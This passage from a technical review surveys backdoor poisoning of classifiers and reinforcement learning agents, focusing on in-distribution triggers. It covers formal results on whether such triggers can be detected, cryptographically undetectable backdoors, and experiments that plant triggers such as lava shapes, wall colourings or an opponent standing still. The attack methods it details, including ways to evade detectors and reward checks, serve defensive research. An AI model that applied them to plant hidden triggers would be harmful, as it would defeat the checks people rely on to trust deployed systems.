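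Few defences suit a user who downloads a reinforcement learning policy without its training data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need that data. Neural Cleanse was built for classifiers with many classes, and STRIP for images that still make sense after being blended with others. Projection is one of the few defences designed for this user's situation, but it is also the one that an in-distribution trigger can most easily defeat. The user can therefore mainly examine the policy's activations and behaviour.

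## Formal results on telling a trigger from an ordinary feature

When an in-distribution trigger escapes one detector, a better detector might still catch it. Several papers therefore study what any detector could achieve. Their results range from no better than guessing to almost always right, mostly because the papers make different assumptions about what the defender knows and what the attacker may do.

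### One dataset, two possible histories

Statisticians who work with corrupted data usually assume a lot about the clean part, such as that its extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has such a description of photographs, and argue that without one, a defender can't tell a trigger from a feature already in the clean data.

They support this with examples rather than a theorem. The hat became a trigger when they pasted it onto correctly labelled cats, and the tennis ball works like a trigger on ImageNet models although nobody has poisoned the data. They also cite an earlier finding that adding antlers to a picture makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

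The reasoning behind the examples can be made precise. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of an honest source's examples, $P_b$ that of the poisoned ones, and $\gamma$ the share that the attacker replaces. The defender then receives data from the mixture

$$P_1 = (1-\gamma)P_0 + \gamma P_b$$

Suppose that an honest source also produces exactly $P_1$, say a website whose users like to dress up their cats. A detector that sees only the data will flag both sources equally often, although only one of them is poisoned, no matter how much data or computing power it has.

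This holds for patches too, since an honest photo agency could stamp a yellow square on some of its pictures, mostly those of one class. But a defender can safely assume that hardly any honest source puts yellow squares on stop signs and labels them as speed limits, whereas plenty of honest sources could have photographs of cats in hats. By this argument, in-distribution triggers are harder to detect only because the defender can't rely on an assumption that works well against patches. Outside information can partly replace that assumption. For example, a second, trusted collection of cat photographs would show how often cats wear hats, and a large excess of hats in the suspect data would be a reason to look closer.

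The demonstrations are weaker than the argument. Khaddaj and colleagues call their hat pictures only "at least somewhat" realistic, and suggest that careful editing or an image generator could make them look more in-distribution. A program that looks for pasted edges might well detect the current versions. The tennis ball is also an odd example of misbehaviour, since a photograph containing one does show a tennis ball. Antlers are a better example, because adding them to a frog does not make it a deer.

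### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since a defender has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues look for an assumption that an attacker can't break without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

A feature, in their definition, is any yes-or-no property $\phi$ of an input, such as having cat ears or containing the trigger. Its support $\Phi(S)$ is the set of examples in the training set $S$ that have the property. To define strength, imagine training many models on random subsets of $S$. For each example, take the margin, which is the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. For a poisoned example with a false label, the margin is high when the model does what the attacker wants. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with the feature, over models that saw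 exactly $k$ examples with the feature but not the one under test. The strength is the gain from one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Adding one more training photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's performance on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while sky and grass are weak features.

If $p$ examples contain the trigger and each random subset holds a share $\alpha$ of the data, a typical subset has about $\alpha p$ of them. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that at $k = \alpha p$, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with the same number of examples by at least some $\delta > 0$. They justify this by the attack's success. A model trained without poison doesn't respond to the trigger, so $g(0)$ is low, and a model trained on all the poisoned examples does, so $g(p)$ is high. The curve must rise steeply somewhere in between. If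 another feature's curve rose more steeply, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

The justification has a gap, because the method measures the curve only at $\alpha p$, and the curve could rise steeply elsewhere. A feature's strength also doesn't show that an attacker planted it, since even an unpoisoned dataset has a strongest feature. On such a dataset, the method would delete good images, such as pictures of a rare dog.

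Measuring strength directly requires knowing which feature to measure, which is what the defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, an existing technique that treats the outcome of training as a sum of contributions. For each example $z$, it gives every training example $i$ a weight $w_{z,i}$, chosen so that the weights of the examples in a subset $S'$ add up to the margin on $z$ after training on that subset:

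$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

A feature's strength is then roughly the average weight that examples with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that other examples have on them. The paper proves that this estimate is off by at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\varepsilon$ bounds the mean squared error of the datamodels and $C$ is a constant.

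The weights can be arranged in a square table with a row and a column for every training example. Each poisoned example helps the model learn the attacker's label for the others, so the weights are large where the poisoned examples' rows and columns cross. The defender looks for the $p$ examples whose block of the table has the largest sum, after a correction for examples that influence everything. By a second lemma, these are exactly the poisoned examples if the assumption about strength holds with $\delta > 2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$.

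That guarantee covers only the exact solution, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for large tables. A commercial solver needed several days for a single simplified instance. The researchers instead start with a random set of examples, repeatedly swap one member for one outsider, choosing the swap that raises the sum most, and stop when no swap helps. Because they don't know $p$, they try ten set sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each. Examples score higher the more of the resulting sets they appear in, and small sets count for more. The researchers delete the highest-scoring tenth and retrain.

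### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. They compared their method with several others, including Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), a defence by Jin and co-authors that assumes poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones. The last five columns give the final network's accuracy, in percent, on images with the trigger.

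| Setting | Labels of poisoned images | Poisoned share | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2 | False | 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | False | 1.5% | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | False | 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| 5 | Correct | 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
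| 6 | Correct | 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | Correct | 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8 | Correct | 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

In settings 5 and 6, the researchers also distorted the poisoned images slightly before adding the trigger, as in an earlier attack of this kind. They left out the distortion in settings 7 and 8 and needed more poisoned images.

The datamodel method works in every setting, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL does slightly better in the first six settings and takes far less compute than the datamodel method, which requires training 100,000 networks. The datamodel method has a clear lead only in setting 8. Activation clustering is almost useless against false labels here, although it separated poisoned digits from clean ones almost perfectly in its designers' tests.

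Before running the search, Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to check whether those images had the highest estimated strength. The AUROC was at least 0.97 in seven settings but only 0.609 in setting 2, where 2,500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. A random half of that data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the networks had already learned the backdoor so well that one more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, as the gap in the justification allows. Using subsets of 30% instead of 50% raised the AUROC to 0.993. A real defender would have trouble making this fix, because the researchers found the problem by looking at images they knew to be poisoned. The search, which doesn't use that information, produced scores with AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.955.

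According to the paper's appendix, the triggers were a black pixel in the top left corner, a 3 by 3 black square in the same corner, and a set of three small marks in different places. The researchers never ran the detector on the hat, so the claim that it treats hats and patches alike rests on the strength assumption alone. Settings 7 and 8 come closest to the hat experiment, because the attacker there only adds a trigger to correctly labelled pictures. The method did well in both, but the CIFAR-10 triggers, unlike hats, do not occur naturally in pictures of other classes.

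### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. A fair coin toss determines whether $N$ training examples come from the clean distribution $P_0$ or from the mixture $P_1$ above, and the detector must identify which. It is an $\alpha$-error detector only if its error probability is at most $\alpha$ for every pair $(P_0, P_b)$ the defender wants to cover. Random guessing achieves $\alpha = 1/2$.

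The theorem gives the detector a generous amount of help. It sees the training data and knows $P_0$ exactly, where a real defender might have only the finished model and a few clean samples. What it doesn't know is $P_b$. To keep the problem from being trivially hopeless, the theorem requires clean and poisoned data to differ by a certain amount. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, with 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. The pairs to cover are all those with

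$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b) \ge 1 - \beta$$

If there are infinitely many possible examples and $\beta$ is above zero, every detector has $\alpha = 1/2$. For each detector, some clean distribution and some attack exist against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples $|\mathcal{X}|$ is finite but large, the detector needs at least about

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}| \ln \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

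training examples. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of about $10^{942}$ examples for MNIST and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10. Only for very small tables of data is the minimum within reach, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where it is about ten.

When $\beta = 0$, the obstacle disappears because the two distributions do not overlap. A detector that knows $P_0$ can look for an example that $P_0$ never produces. It errs only if the coin selects the poisoned dataset and that dataset happens to contain no poisoned examples, which has probability $\frac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)^N$. With 1,000 examples and 1% poison, that is about 2 in 100,000.

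The contrast between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta > 0$ is the closest result in these papers to a proof of Ashcraft and Karra's hypothesis. The distributions are disjoint if the source never produces the trigger, but they can overlap by up to $q$ if the trigger appears in a share $q$ of honest examples. For example, if one honest photograph in a thousand shows a cat in a hat, $\beta = 0.001$ would cover correctly labelled cats in hats.

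But an example in this theorem includes its label. If an attacker labels a dog in a hat "cat" and the honest source never makes such mistakes, $P_0$ cannot produce that example, even if dogs in hats are common. An in-distribution trigger with a false label can therefore be among the cases the theorem counts as easy to detect. In practice, nobody knows $P_0$ well enough to tell whether it could produce a given labelled photograph.

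The theorem is also about the worst case, which may be of no use to an attacker because the theorem's definitions do not require the backdoor to work. Suppose all possible pictures are equally likely and the attacker draws his poison from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. The poisoned data look exactly like clean data until pictures start to repeat, which becomes likely only when $N$ approaches the square root of the size of the secret set. This is the same reasoning as for the wall colourings, and it explains the square root in the bound. But the pictures in the secret set have nothing in common that a network could learn as a trigger.

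Pichler and colleagues show that a working backdoor can also exploit changes a detector doesn't measure, using an example with two classes of points in a plane. The detector projects all the points onto a line and runs a standard statistical test on the result. An attacker who knows the line flips the labels of half the points and moves them so that their projections still follow the clean distribution. With 150 points, the test gives a p-value of 0.24, so it doesn't detect the attack, although the classifier's decision boundary has shifted. Points moved in this way can lie far outside the clean data, so a detector that projects onto the wrong line can miss even a clearly out-of-distribution trigger.

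A companion theorem shows when detection is possible. With a finite number of possible examples, an $\alpha$-error detector that knows $P_0$ exists whenever the training set is large enough, namely when

$$N > \frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2} \, \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}|}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a defender sorts every example into one of ten kinds and a tenth of the data is poisoned. With $\beta = 0.1$, about 37,000 examples are enough for an error below 5%. The clean and poisoned data must still differ this much after the sorting, so the defender has to choose kinds that capture the trigger, which amounts to guessing what the attacker did. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection requires specific assumptions about the data or the attack, much as Khaddaj and colleagues had argued from examples. They also complain that almost all researchers test defences only on backdoored models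 and don't report how often a defence flags a clean one. Such false positives are the error to expect when triggers resemble ordinary features.

### Poison works best where clean data are scarce

Triggered inputs that resemble clean data are harder to detect, but they also make the backdoor harder to plant. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, quantify this tradeoff for a simple trigger, a fixed vector $\eta$ added to the input. In their two-class setting, the attacker picks a share $\rho$ of the training examples, adds $\eta$ to each of their inputs and sets their labels to 0. The attack succeeds if, as the number of training examples $n$ grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as the errors on clean inputs of a model trained only on clean data.

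Their first theorem bounds the poisoned model's risk (its average loss) on clean inputs:

$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r_{\text{poi}}}{1-\rho} + \frac{C}{(1-\rho)^a}\Big[\max_{i=0,1} h_i\big(\|\eta\|/4\big)\Big]^a$$

The bound for triggered inputs is the same with $\rho$ in place of $1-\rho$. The term $r_{\text{poi}}$ is the risk on the poisoned mixture, which goes to zero for many learning methods as $n$ grows, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the loss function. The important term is $h_i(\|\eta\|/4)$, the probability that a clean member of class $i$ lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction.

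The theorem requires three conditions. Within each class, the data must never become denser away from the class average. The loss function must not jump when predictions change slightly. A trigger that points from one class average towards the other must be long enough relative to the distance between them. A lower bound under similar conditions shows that the model must make errors if the trigger moves inputs to a region where clean data are dense.

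If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and $\rho$ stays fixed, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which clean data vary least. In that direction, the attack succeeds when $\|\eta\|^2$ is above some constant times $\ln n$ and fails when it is below a smaller constant times $\ln n$. This result also assumes that learning from poisoned data converges as fast as learning from clean data. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small, which helps to explain why triggers invisible to people can work.

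In a simulation with 100 training points, a fifth of them poisoned, the error on triggered points was smallest when the trigger lay along the direction of least variance, which was also at right angles to the line between the class averages. On CIFAR-10, three more recent attacks changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to each dimension's standard deviation, than the square patch of BadNets did. This agrees with the theory, although the attacks differ in many other ways.

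The result is unfavorable to an attacker who wants an in-distribution trigger. In the earlier example of an observation made of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1, the trigger has to be about 10.3 standard deviations long for the probability $h$ to fall to 1%. That is a shift of 1.03 along the second axis but 31 along the first. The inconspicuous trigger described earlier, a shift of 3 along the first axis, has an $h$ of about 80%, so the bound gives the attacker no useful guarantee. Poison works best in the directions that safe-subspace projection removes and in which a detector of unlikely inputs is most sensitive.

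An in-distribution trigger also has to compete with honest examples that contain it. Suppose the trigger appears in a share $q$ of clean training examples, all with labels other than the attacker's. Then poisoned examples make up

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)q}$$

of all examples with the trigger. With 1% poison and a trigger that occurs once in a thousand clean examples, that is 91%, and a model that goes by the majority learns the attacker's label. If the trigger occurs in one clean example out of ten, the share is only 9%, and the honest labels win unless the poisoned examples have something else in common. An attacker can pay for a common trigger with more poison, which makes the poison easier to find, or choose a rarer trigger.

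However, the theory covers only constant shifts, which leaves out many in-distribution triggers, such as the hat and the ball in Breakout. When wall colourings are all equally likely, clean data don't become rarer in any direction, and an attacker who picks one colouring as the trigger gives up only one clean input in ten million. A rare trigger can therefore look ordinary and still meet the separation requirement.

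Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, had earlier traced a learning problem's vulnerability to what they call memorisation capacity, the number of separate sets of inputs to which the learner could assign arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the true labels on clean data with probability 1. One of their theorems assumes that the clean data use only some of the available features, that the trigger leaves those features unchanged and appears in an unused one, and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. Under these conditions, the attack succeeds once there are enough poisoned examples, even if they are a vanishing share of the training data. For linear classifiers with many more dimensions than the data need, a randomly chosen direction works as the trigger.

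The definition of memorisation capacity excludes any in-distribution trigger that occurs in clean data with positive probability, because giving false labels to inputs with that trigger would make the classifier wrong on some of them. The theory therefore explains why foreign patches are so easy to plant, but not how hard it is to plant other triggers.

### Undetectable backdoors with unnatural triggers

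In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that a trigger can escape every test without looking ordinary, so undetectability does not identify a trigger as in-distribution. They consider a dishonest company that trains models for clients, and they base their triggers on cryptography.

In the first construction, the company adds a digital signature check to the model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and the backdoor activates if the signature is valid. In a loan application, triggering it could mean changing the last digits of the amount requested. Cryptographers commonly assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are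 easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, no efficient test that only queries the model can find an input on which it differs from the same model without the backdoor. Someone who has seen other people's triggered inputs still can't make a new one. However, a client who examines the model's code might notice the signature check.

The second construction hides a backdoor even from a client who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm and data but tampers with the random weights, hiding a secret vector in them. Adding this vector to any input flips the model's answer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test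 can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the vector and use it.

Both constructions require triggered inputs to be a vanishing share of the data, since the model would otherwise lose accuracy. A valid signature will not occur by chance, whereas an ordinary feature such as a hat appears often. These backdoors rely on the difficulty of a computation for protection, not on the variety of the data.

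The results do not carry over to data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral signatures as a sign that backdoors planted by poisoning are probably detectable. They also describe neutralising a backdoor without detecting it, by averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change and the data and correct answers meet certain smoothness conditions. Such averaging might remove the effect of a secret change to a few digits, but probably not the effect of a hat, since alterations large enough to hide a hat would also hide much of the picture.

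### Triggers drawn at random from the data

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) find conditions under which the defender nearly always wins, even though the trigger comes from the data distribution. Under these conditions, a defender has more hope against a trigger that looks like any other input than the theorems of Pichler and colleagues and of Goldwasser and colleagues might suggest.

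In one formal game, the attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an honest yes-or-no classifier $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. Knowing $x^*$, the attacker builds a backdoored classifier $f^*$, also from $\mathcal{F}$, that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

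The defender can't detect the trigger from the input alone, since it has the same distribution as any other input, but they can also label as many random inputs as they like with the suspect classifier. They label a small random sample this way and use it to predict the right answer for the given input. If the classifier gives a different answer, that counts as a vote for a backdoor. They repeat this with fresh samples and take the majority vote. The samples have to be small enough that they rarely include an input on which $f^*$ is wrong, but large enough to learn from.

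How large that is depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, which is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers in the class can assign labels in every possible combination. With unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor", for classes with a large VC dimension. The defender can be almost certain of winning if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, and can only guess if it is far above.

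In the wall-colouring example, a backdoor that responds to a single colouring has $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-7}$. If the classifier is a simple linear rule on 54 yes-or-no inputs (nine squares in six possible colours), the VC dimension is at most 55, so the product of $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension is at most about 5 in a million. The rule's answers on other colourings then reveal the correct answer on the trigger. If the classifier can be any table of answers, the VC dimension is the number of colourings and the product is 1. The other answers then reveal nothing about the trigger, even though it is just as ordinary as before. Large neural networks are flexible, so for them the theorem is likely to guarantee success only against backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

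The result requires a randomly chosen trigger. An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick an input on which two classifiers in the class disagree and call either of them the honest one, which brings back the problem of one dataset with two possible histories. Christiano and colleagues show that an ordinary-looking trigger is not enough to escape detection, but because real attackers choose their triggers, the result doesn't guarantee that a defender will catch a carefully chosen one.

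The defender's computing power also matters. If an efficient algorithm can learn $\mathcal{F}$ from examples, then an efficient defence exists. For small decision trees and uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if $\mathcal{F}$ contains all polynomial-size circuits, which can express any computation of reasonable length, then under cryptographic assumptions no efficient defender can reliably win, even when given the trigger and a full description of the classifier.

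## Experiments that plant in-distribution triggers in reinforcement learning agents

In theory, a trigger that resembles clean data is harder to plant than one that does not, but the proofs mostly cover classifiers and triggers that shift every input by the same amount. Reinforcement learning adds other difficulties, because the agent has to detect the trigger while moving around and may have to act on it over many steps. Several teams have nevertheless planted in-distribution triggers in such agents, though the resources required varied widely.

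### The contrast: a patch on the screen

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) adapted the patch attack to agents that play Atari games. The trigger was a 3 by 3 square of a single shade in the top left corner of the latest frame. During training, the attacker can intercept and change what passes between the game and the agent.

In the strong version of the attack, the attacker adds the square to an occasional observation and overrides the agent's action. Half of the time he substitutes the action he wants and sets the reward to 1, and the other half he substitutes a different one and sets the reward to −1. The agent learns that the action the attacker wants is best whenever the square is present. In the weak version, the attacker can't override actions, so he lets the agent choose and sets the reward to 1 if it chooses the action he wants and −1 if it doesn't.

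With 20,000 of 80 million training observations poisoned (0.025%), agents across six games took the attacker's action 99 to 100% of the time when the square was present. In Breakout, an agent poisoned with the strong attack lost a life after 24 steps on average if the square stayed on the screen, compared with 723 steps for a clean agent. Without the square, the poisoned agent lasted about as long as the clean one. To use the backdoor, the attacker still has to alter the agent's observations at deployment.

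### Two tasks in one agent

Ashcraft and Karra removed the intermediary and had the environment itself produce the triggered observations. They treat normal behaviour and the attacker's behaviour as two tasks. They use a standard learning algorithm to train one agent on several parallel copies of the environment, some clean and some triggered, with different rewards for each kind. The agent must infer from its observations which task it faces.

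The 2019 paper *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* describes an earlier example, in which an agent is trained in a small grid world that alternates between a normal and a "trojan" environment. Training uses the trojan environment more often when the agent's performance there lags behind.

Ashcraft and Karra first planted two simple triggers in Atari Boxing, using eight clean environments and two triggered ones. One trigger multiplied the numbers in the game's memory by 10 and kept the remainder after division by 255, and the other greyed out the top left corner of the screen. In triggered environments they reversed the sign of the reward, so the agent learned to lose. Both agents scored 52 on average without the trigger, and −66 and −60 with it.

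In the grid world built for the in-distribution trigger, the agent must reach a green square without stepping into lava. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains an extra line of three lava squares. The trigger is present when this line and the river form a cross or a T. Once the agent sees this shape, it gets a reward only for entering one of the trigger's lava squares. Every layout with the shape is a valid layout of the ordinary game.

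After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and entered the trigger's lava in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the trigger. With 100 episodes, the true rate of entering the lava could be anywhere from about 87% to 97%. The result comes from a single agent, so we can't tell from it how often such training fails.

Ashcraft and Karra's other example is Pursuit, a game in which a team of agents must surround a randomly moving target. They took a trained agent and continued its training, but now rewarded it for being one step away from surrounding the target and penalized it for surrounding the target. After about 1.2 million frames, the agent often got one step away and stopped there.

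The Pursuit agent shows that a trigger can arise from the behaviour of several agents, which would be hard to create by editing observations. It is less convincing as a backdoor, because the trigger occurs when a team is one step away from surrounding its target, and this happens in practically every successful hunt. Ashcraft and Karra give no figure for the agent's clean performance, but a buyer who tested it would probably soon notice that it never completes the capture.

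### An opponent's moves as the trigger

An attacker who takes part in the environment can produce the trigger through their own actions. In *Stop-and-Go* (2020), the victim is an autonomous vehicle controller meant to smooth out traffic jams. The trigger is a combination of vehicle positions and speeds, and the backdoor makes the controller accelerate or brake at the wrong moment.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) plants an in-distribution trigger in agents that play two-player games with simulated legged bodies. In the main experiments, the opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a few steps, and the victim then plays to lose. The victim needs memory because it has to keep losing after the opponent starts moving again.

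To build the backdoor, they first trained an agent to lose quickly, by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every step the game lasted. It had to lose quickly because the victim's memory of the trigger fades. They then wrote a program that played a normal winning policy until the opponent showed the trigger, and the losing policy afterwards. Because such an obvious switch in the code would deter buyers, they recorded games played by this program and trained a single network with memory to imitate its play.

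The table gives the share of games that the victim won.

| Game | Trigger shown | No trigger | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 23.8% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid bodies | 9.9% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

The trigger lowers the victim's share of wins by 17 to 37 percentage points, a much weaker effect than the nearly total control in TrojDRL. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the victim lost less often than before, 20.8% of games instead of 52.2%, because most triggered games ended in a draw. In Sumo, the backdoor also reduced the victim's wins when nobody triggered it.

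Wang and colleagues wanted a trigger that looks less odd than an abnormal movement but isn't too similar to what normal opponents do. In their attack, the opponent stands still, and a longer pause is more effective but more likely to be noticed by a spectator. In the four-legged version of Run to Goal, the victim won 40.9% of games after a pause of 5 steps and 5.0% after one of 100 steps. The researchers describe the trigger as indiscernible to the human eye, but they report no test with spectators.

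### Four environments with measured success rates

Ashcraft and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with far more agents. In the three grid worlds, they trained agents on eight clean environments alongside two poisoned ones. The first grid world, LavaWorld, is the out-of-distribution case. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one by finding the gap in a line of lava. It sees a 7 by 7 section of the grid as a block of numbers. The trigger multiplies these numbers by a constant or adds one to them, keeping the remainder after division by 256. The agent is then meant to walk into lava.

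Randomized LavaWorld replaces the line with ten lava squares in random places. One trigger is a cross of five lava squares with empty corners, and another is an "arrow" of three. The agent must enter one of the squares that form the trigger, and entering other lava doesn't count. Training began on a smaller grid with five lava squares and no trigger, and poisoned environments were added only after the agent had learned the basic task.

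Success is also hard to score in this environment because the agent can reach the goal without ever seeing the cross, in which case going to the goal is correct. Ashcraft and colleagues placed the cross in or near the agent's view during training and checked in each episode whether the agent had seen it. The poisoned agents they selected for analysis succeeded in 93% of episodes with a cross, but clean agents were also scored as successful in 23 to 25% of them, presumably because they had not seen it. If the poisoned agents missed the cross equally often, they showed the poisoned behavior in about 91% of the episodes in which they saw it.

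In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a ball or a key in its starting room, walks down a corridor, and must go to the matching object at the far end. The walls have random colours. The main trigger is a specific colouring of nine squares at the end of the corridor, one of the ten million equally likely colourings in the earlier calculation. A second trigger uses three squares in the starting room, and the attacker can also combine the two. A poisoned agent should go to the wrong object when the trigger is present. The analysis covers 24 poisoned agents, selected for scoring 100% on both tasks.

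The researchers found that poisoned agents often went to the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially if the walls looked similar to it, a problem that can't be predicted from the trigger's exact odds. Random clean rooms probably give the agent little reason to check all nine squares. Any three squares match the trigger in only one random room in 216, so an agent that checked just three would make a mistake in fewer than 0.5% of clean rooms, but its backdoor would activate about 47,000 times as often as the attacker intended.

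Ashcraft and colleagues addressed this with "close-to-trigger" environments, in which they randomly changed the colours of a few squares in the trigger and rewarded the agent for behaving normally. Four of the eight clean environments were of this kind. They report fewer false activations and better overall performance, but give no figures.

The fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, is a physics simulation of a small three-wheeled car that should drive to a green circle and avoid a red one. The car uses simulated LiDAR to measure the distance to objects in every direction, and moving blocks get in its way. The trigger is two blocks that keep a fixed distance and angle relative to the car, and the backdoor makes the car drive to the red circle and avoid the green one. The poisoned cars reached the green circle in 98% of clean episodes and the red circle in 98% of triggered episodes.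 These averages include agents that the researchers did not select for their success, unlike the averages for the other environments.

### Why the success rates do not isolate the trigger

To compare the environments, Ashcraft and colleagues counted how many of their training runs, across all triggers and settings, produced an agent with a success rate of at least 95%.

| Environment | Trigger type | Clean agents, normal task | Poisoned agents, normal task | Poisoned agents, triggered task |
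|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Out-of-distribution | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | In-distribution | 100.0% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | In-distribution | 50.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | In-distribution | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

These results don't show whether in-distribution triggers are harder or easier to learn, because no environment was used for both types of trigger. Comparing the first two rows suggests that they are much harder, while comparing the first and last suggests the opposite. The environments also differ in the task, the network, the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the required misbehaviour. For example, the agent in Randomized LavaWorld has to find a lava square that belongs to the trigger, while any lava square will do in LavaWorld. In Colorful Memory, even clean agents reached 95% only half of the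 time, so much of the difficulty there comes from the task itself.

The form of the trigger probably matters too. The cross can appear anywhere in the agent's view, among other lava, so the network has to recognise a shape. The two blocks that follow the car keep the same few LiDAR readings almost constant, and Ashcraft and colleagues compare the effect to an intermediary who overwrites those readings. This in-distribution trigger may closely resemble a patch in the network's input, which could help explain why nearly every run succeeded.

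Out-of-distribution triggers also vary a lot in their effects. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed which number in the observation carries the trigger and what value it takes. Attack success and normal performance both fluctuated strongly, sometimes to the point of complete failure. A single kind of arithmetical trigger in LavaWorld therefore can't represent all out-of-distribution triggers.

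A fair comparison would plant the cross and the multiplication trigger in the same version of Randomized LavaWorld, with the same network and budget. Until someone does this, the better evidence that in-distribution triggers take more effort is the extra steps they required, such as steering the cross into view, scoring episodes by what the agent saw, and adding close-to-trigger environments.

### Rewards within natural limits

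Defenders can also check the rewards, since the attacker apparently needs to change them. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier attacks relied on rewards far outside the environment's normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, two earlier attacks, including TrojDRL, produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. A simple check for impossible rewards would catch both attacks without false alarms. Kiourti and colleagues had wanted to stay within the normal range, but they took it to be −1 to 1.

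Limiting the rewards makes the attack much harder if the attacker's action has lasting consequences. Suppose the normal action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the attacker's action ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.99, the normal action is worth 99, while the attacker can give a reward of at most 1 for ending the game. Rathbun and colleagues get around this by editing the record of a finished episode before the agent learns from it. They find steps where the agent's action turned out well, add the trigger to the observation, and replace the recorded action with the attacker's. The agent then learns that the attacker's action leads to good results when the trigger is present.

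This attack succeeded every time in Q\*bert with 0.3% of steps poisoned and all rewards kept within the natural range, while TrojDRL succeeded 22.5% of the time under the same limit. The accompanying proofs assume that triggered and ordinary observations form two separate sets, so they don't cover in-distribution triggers.

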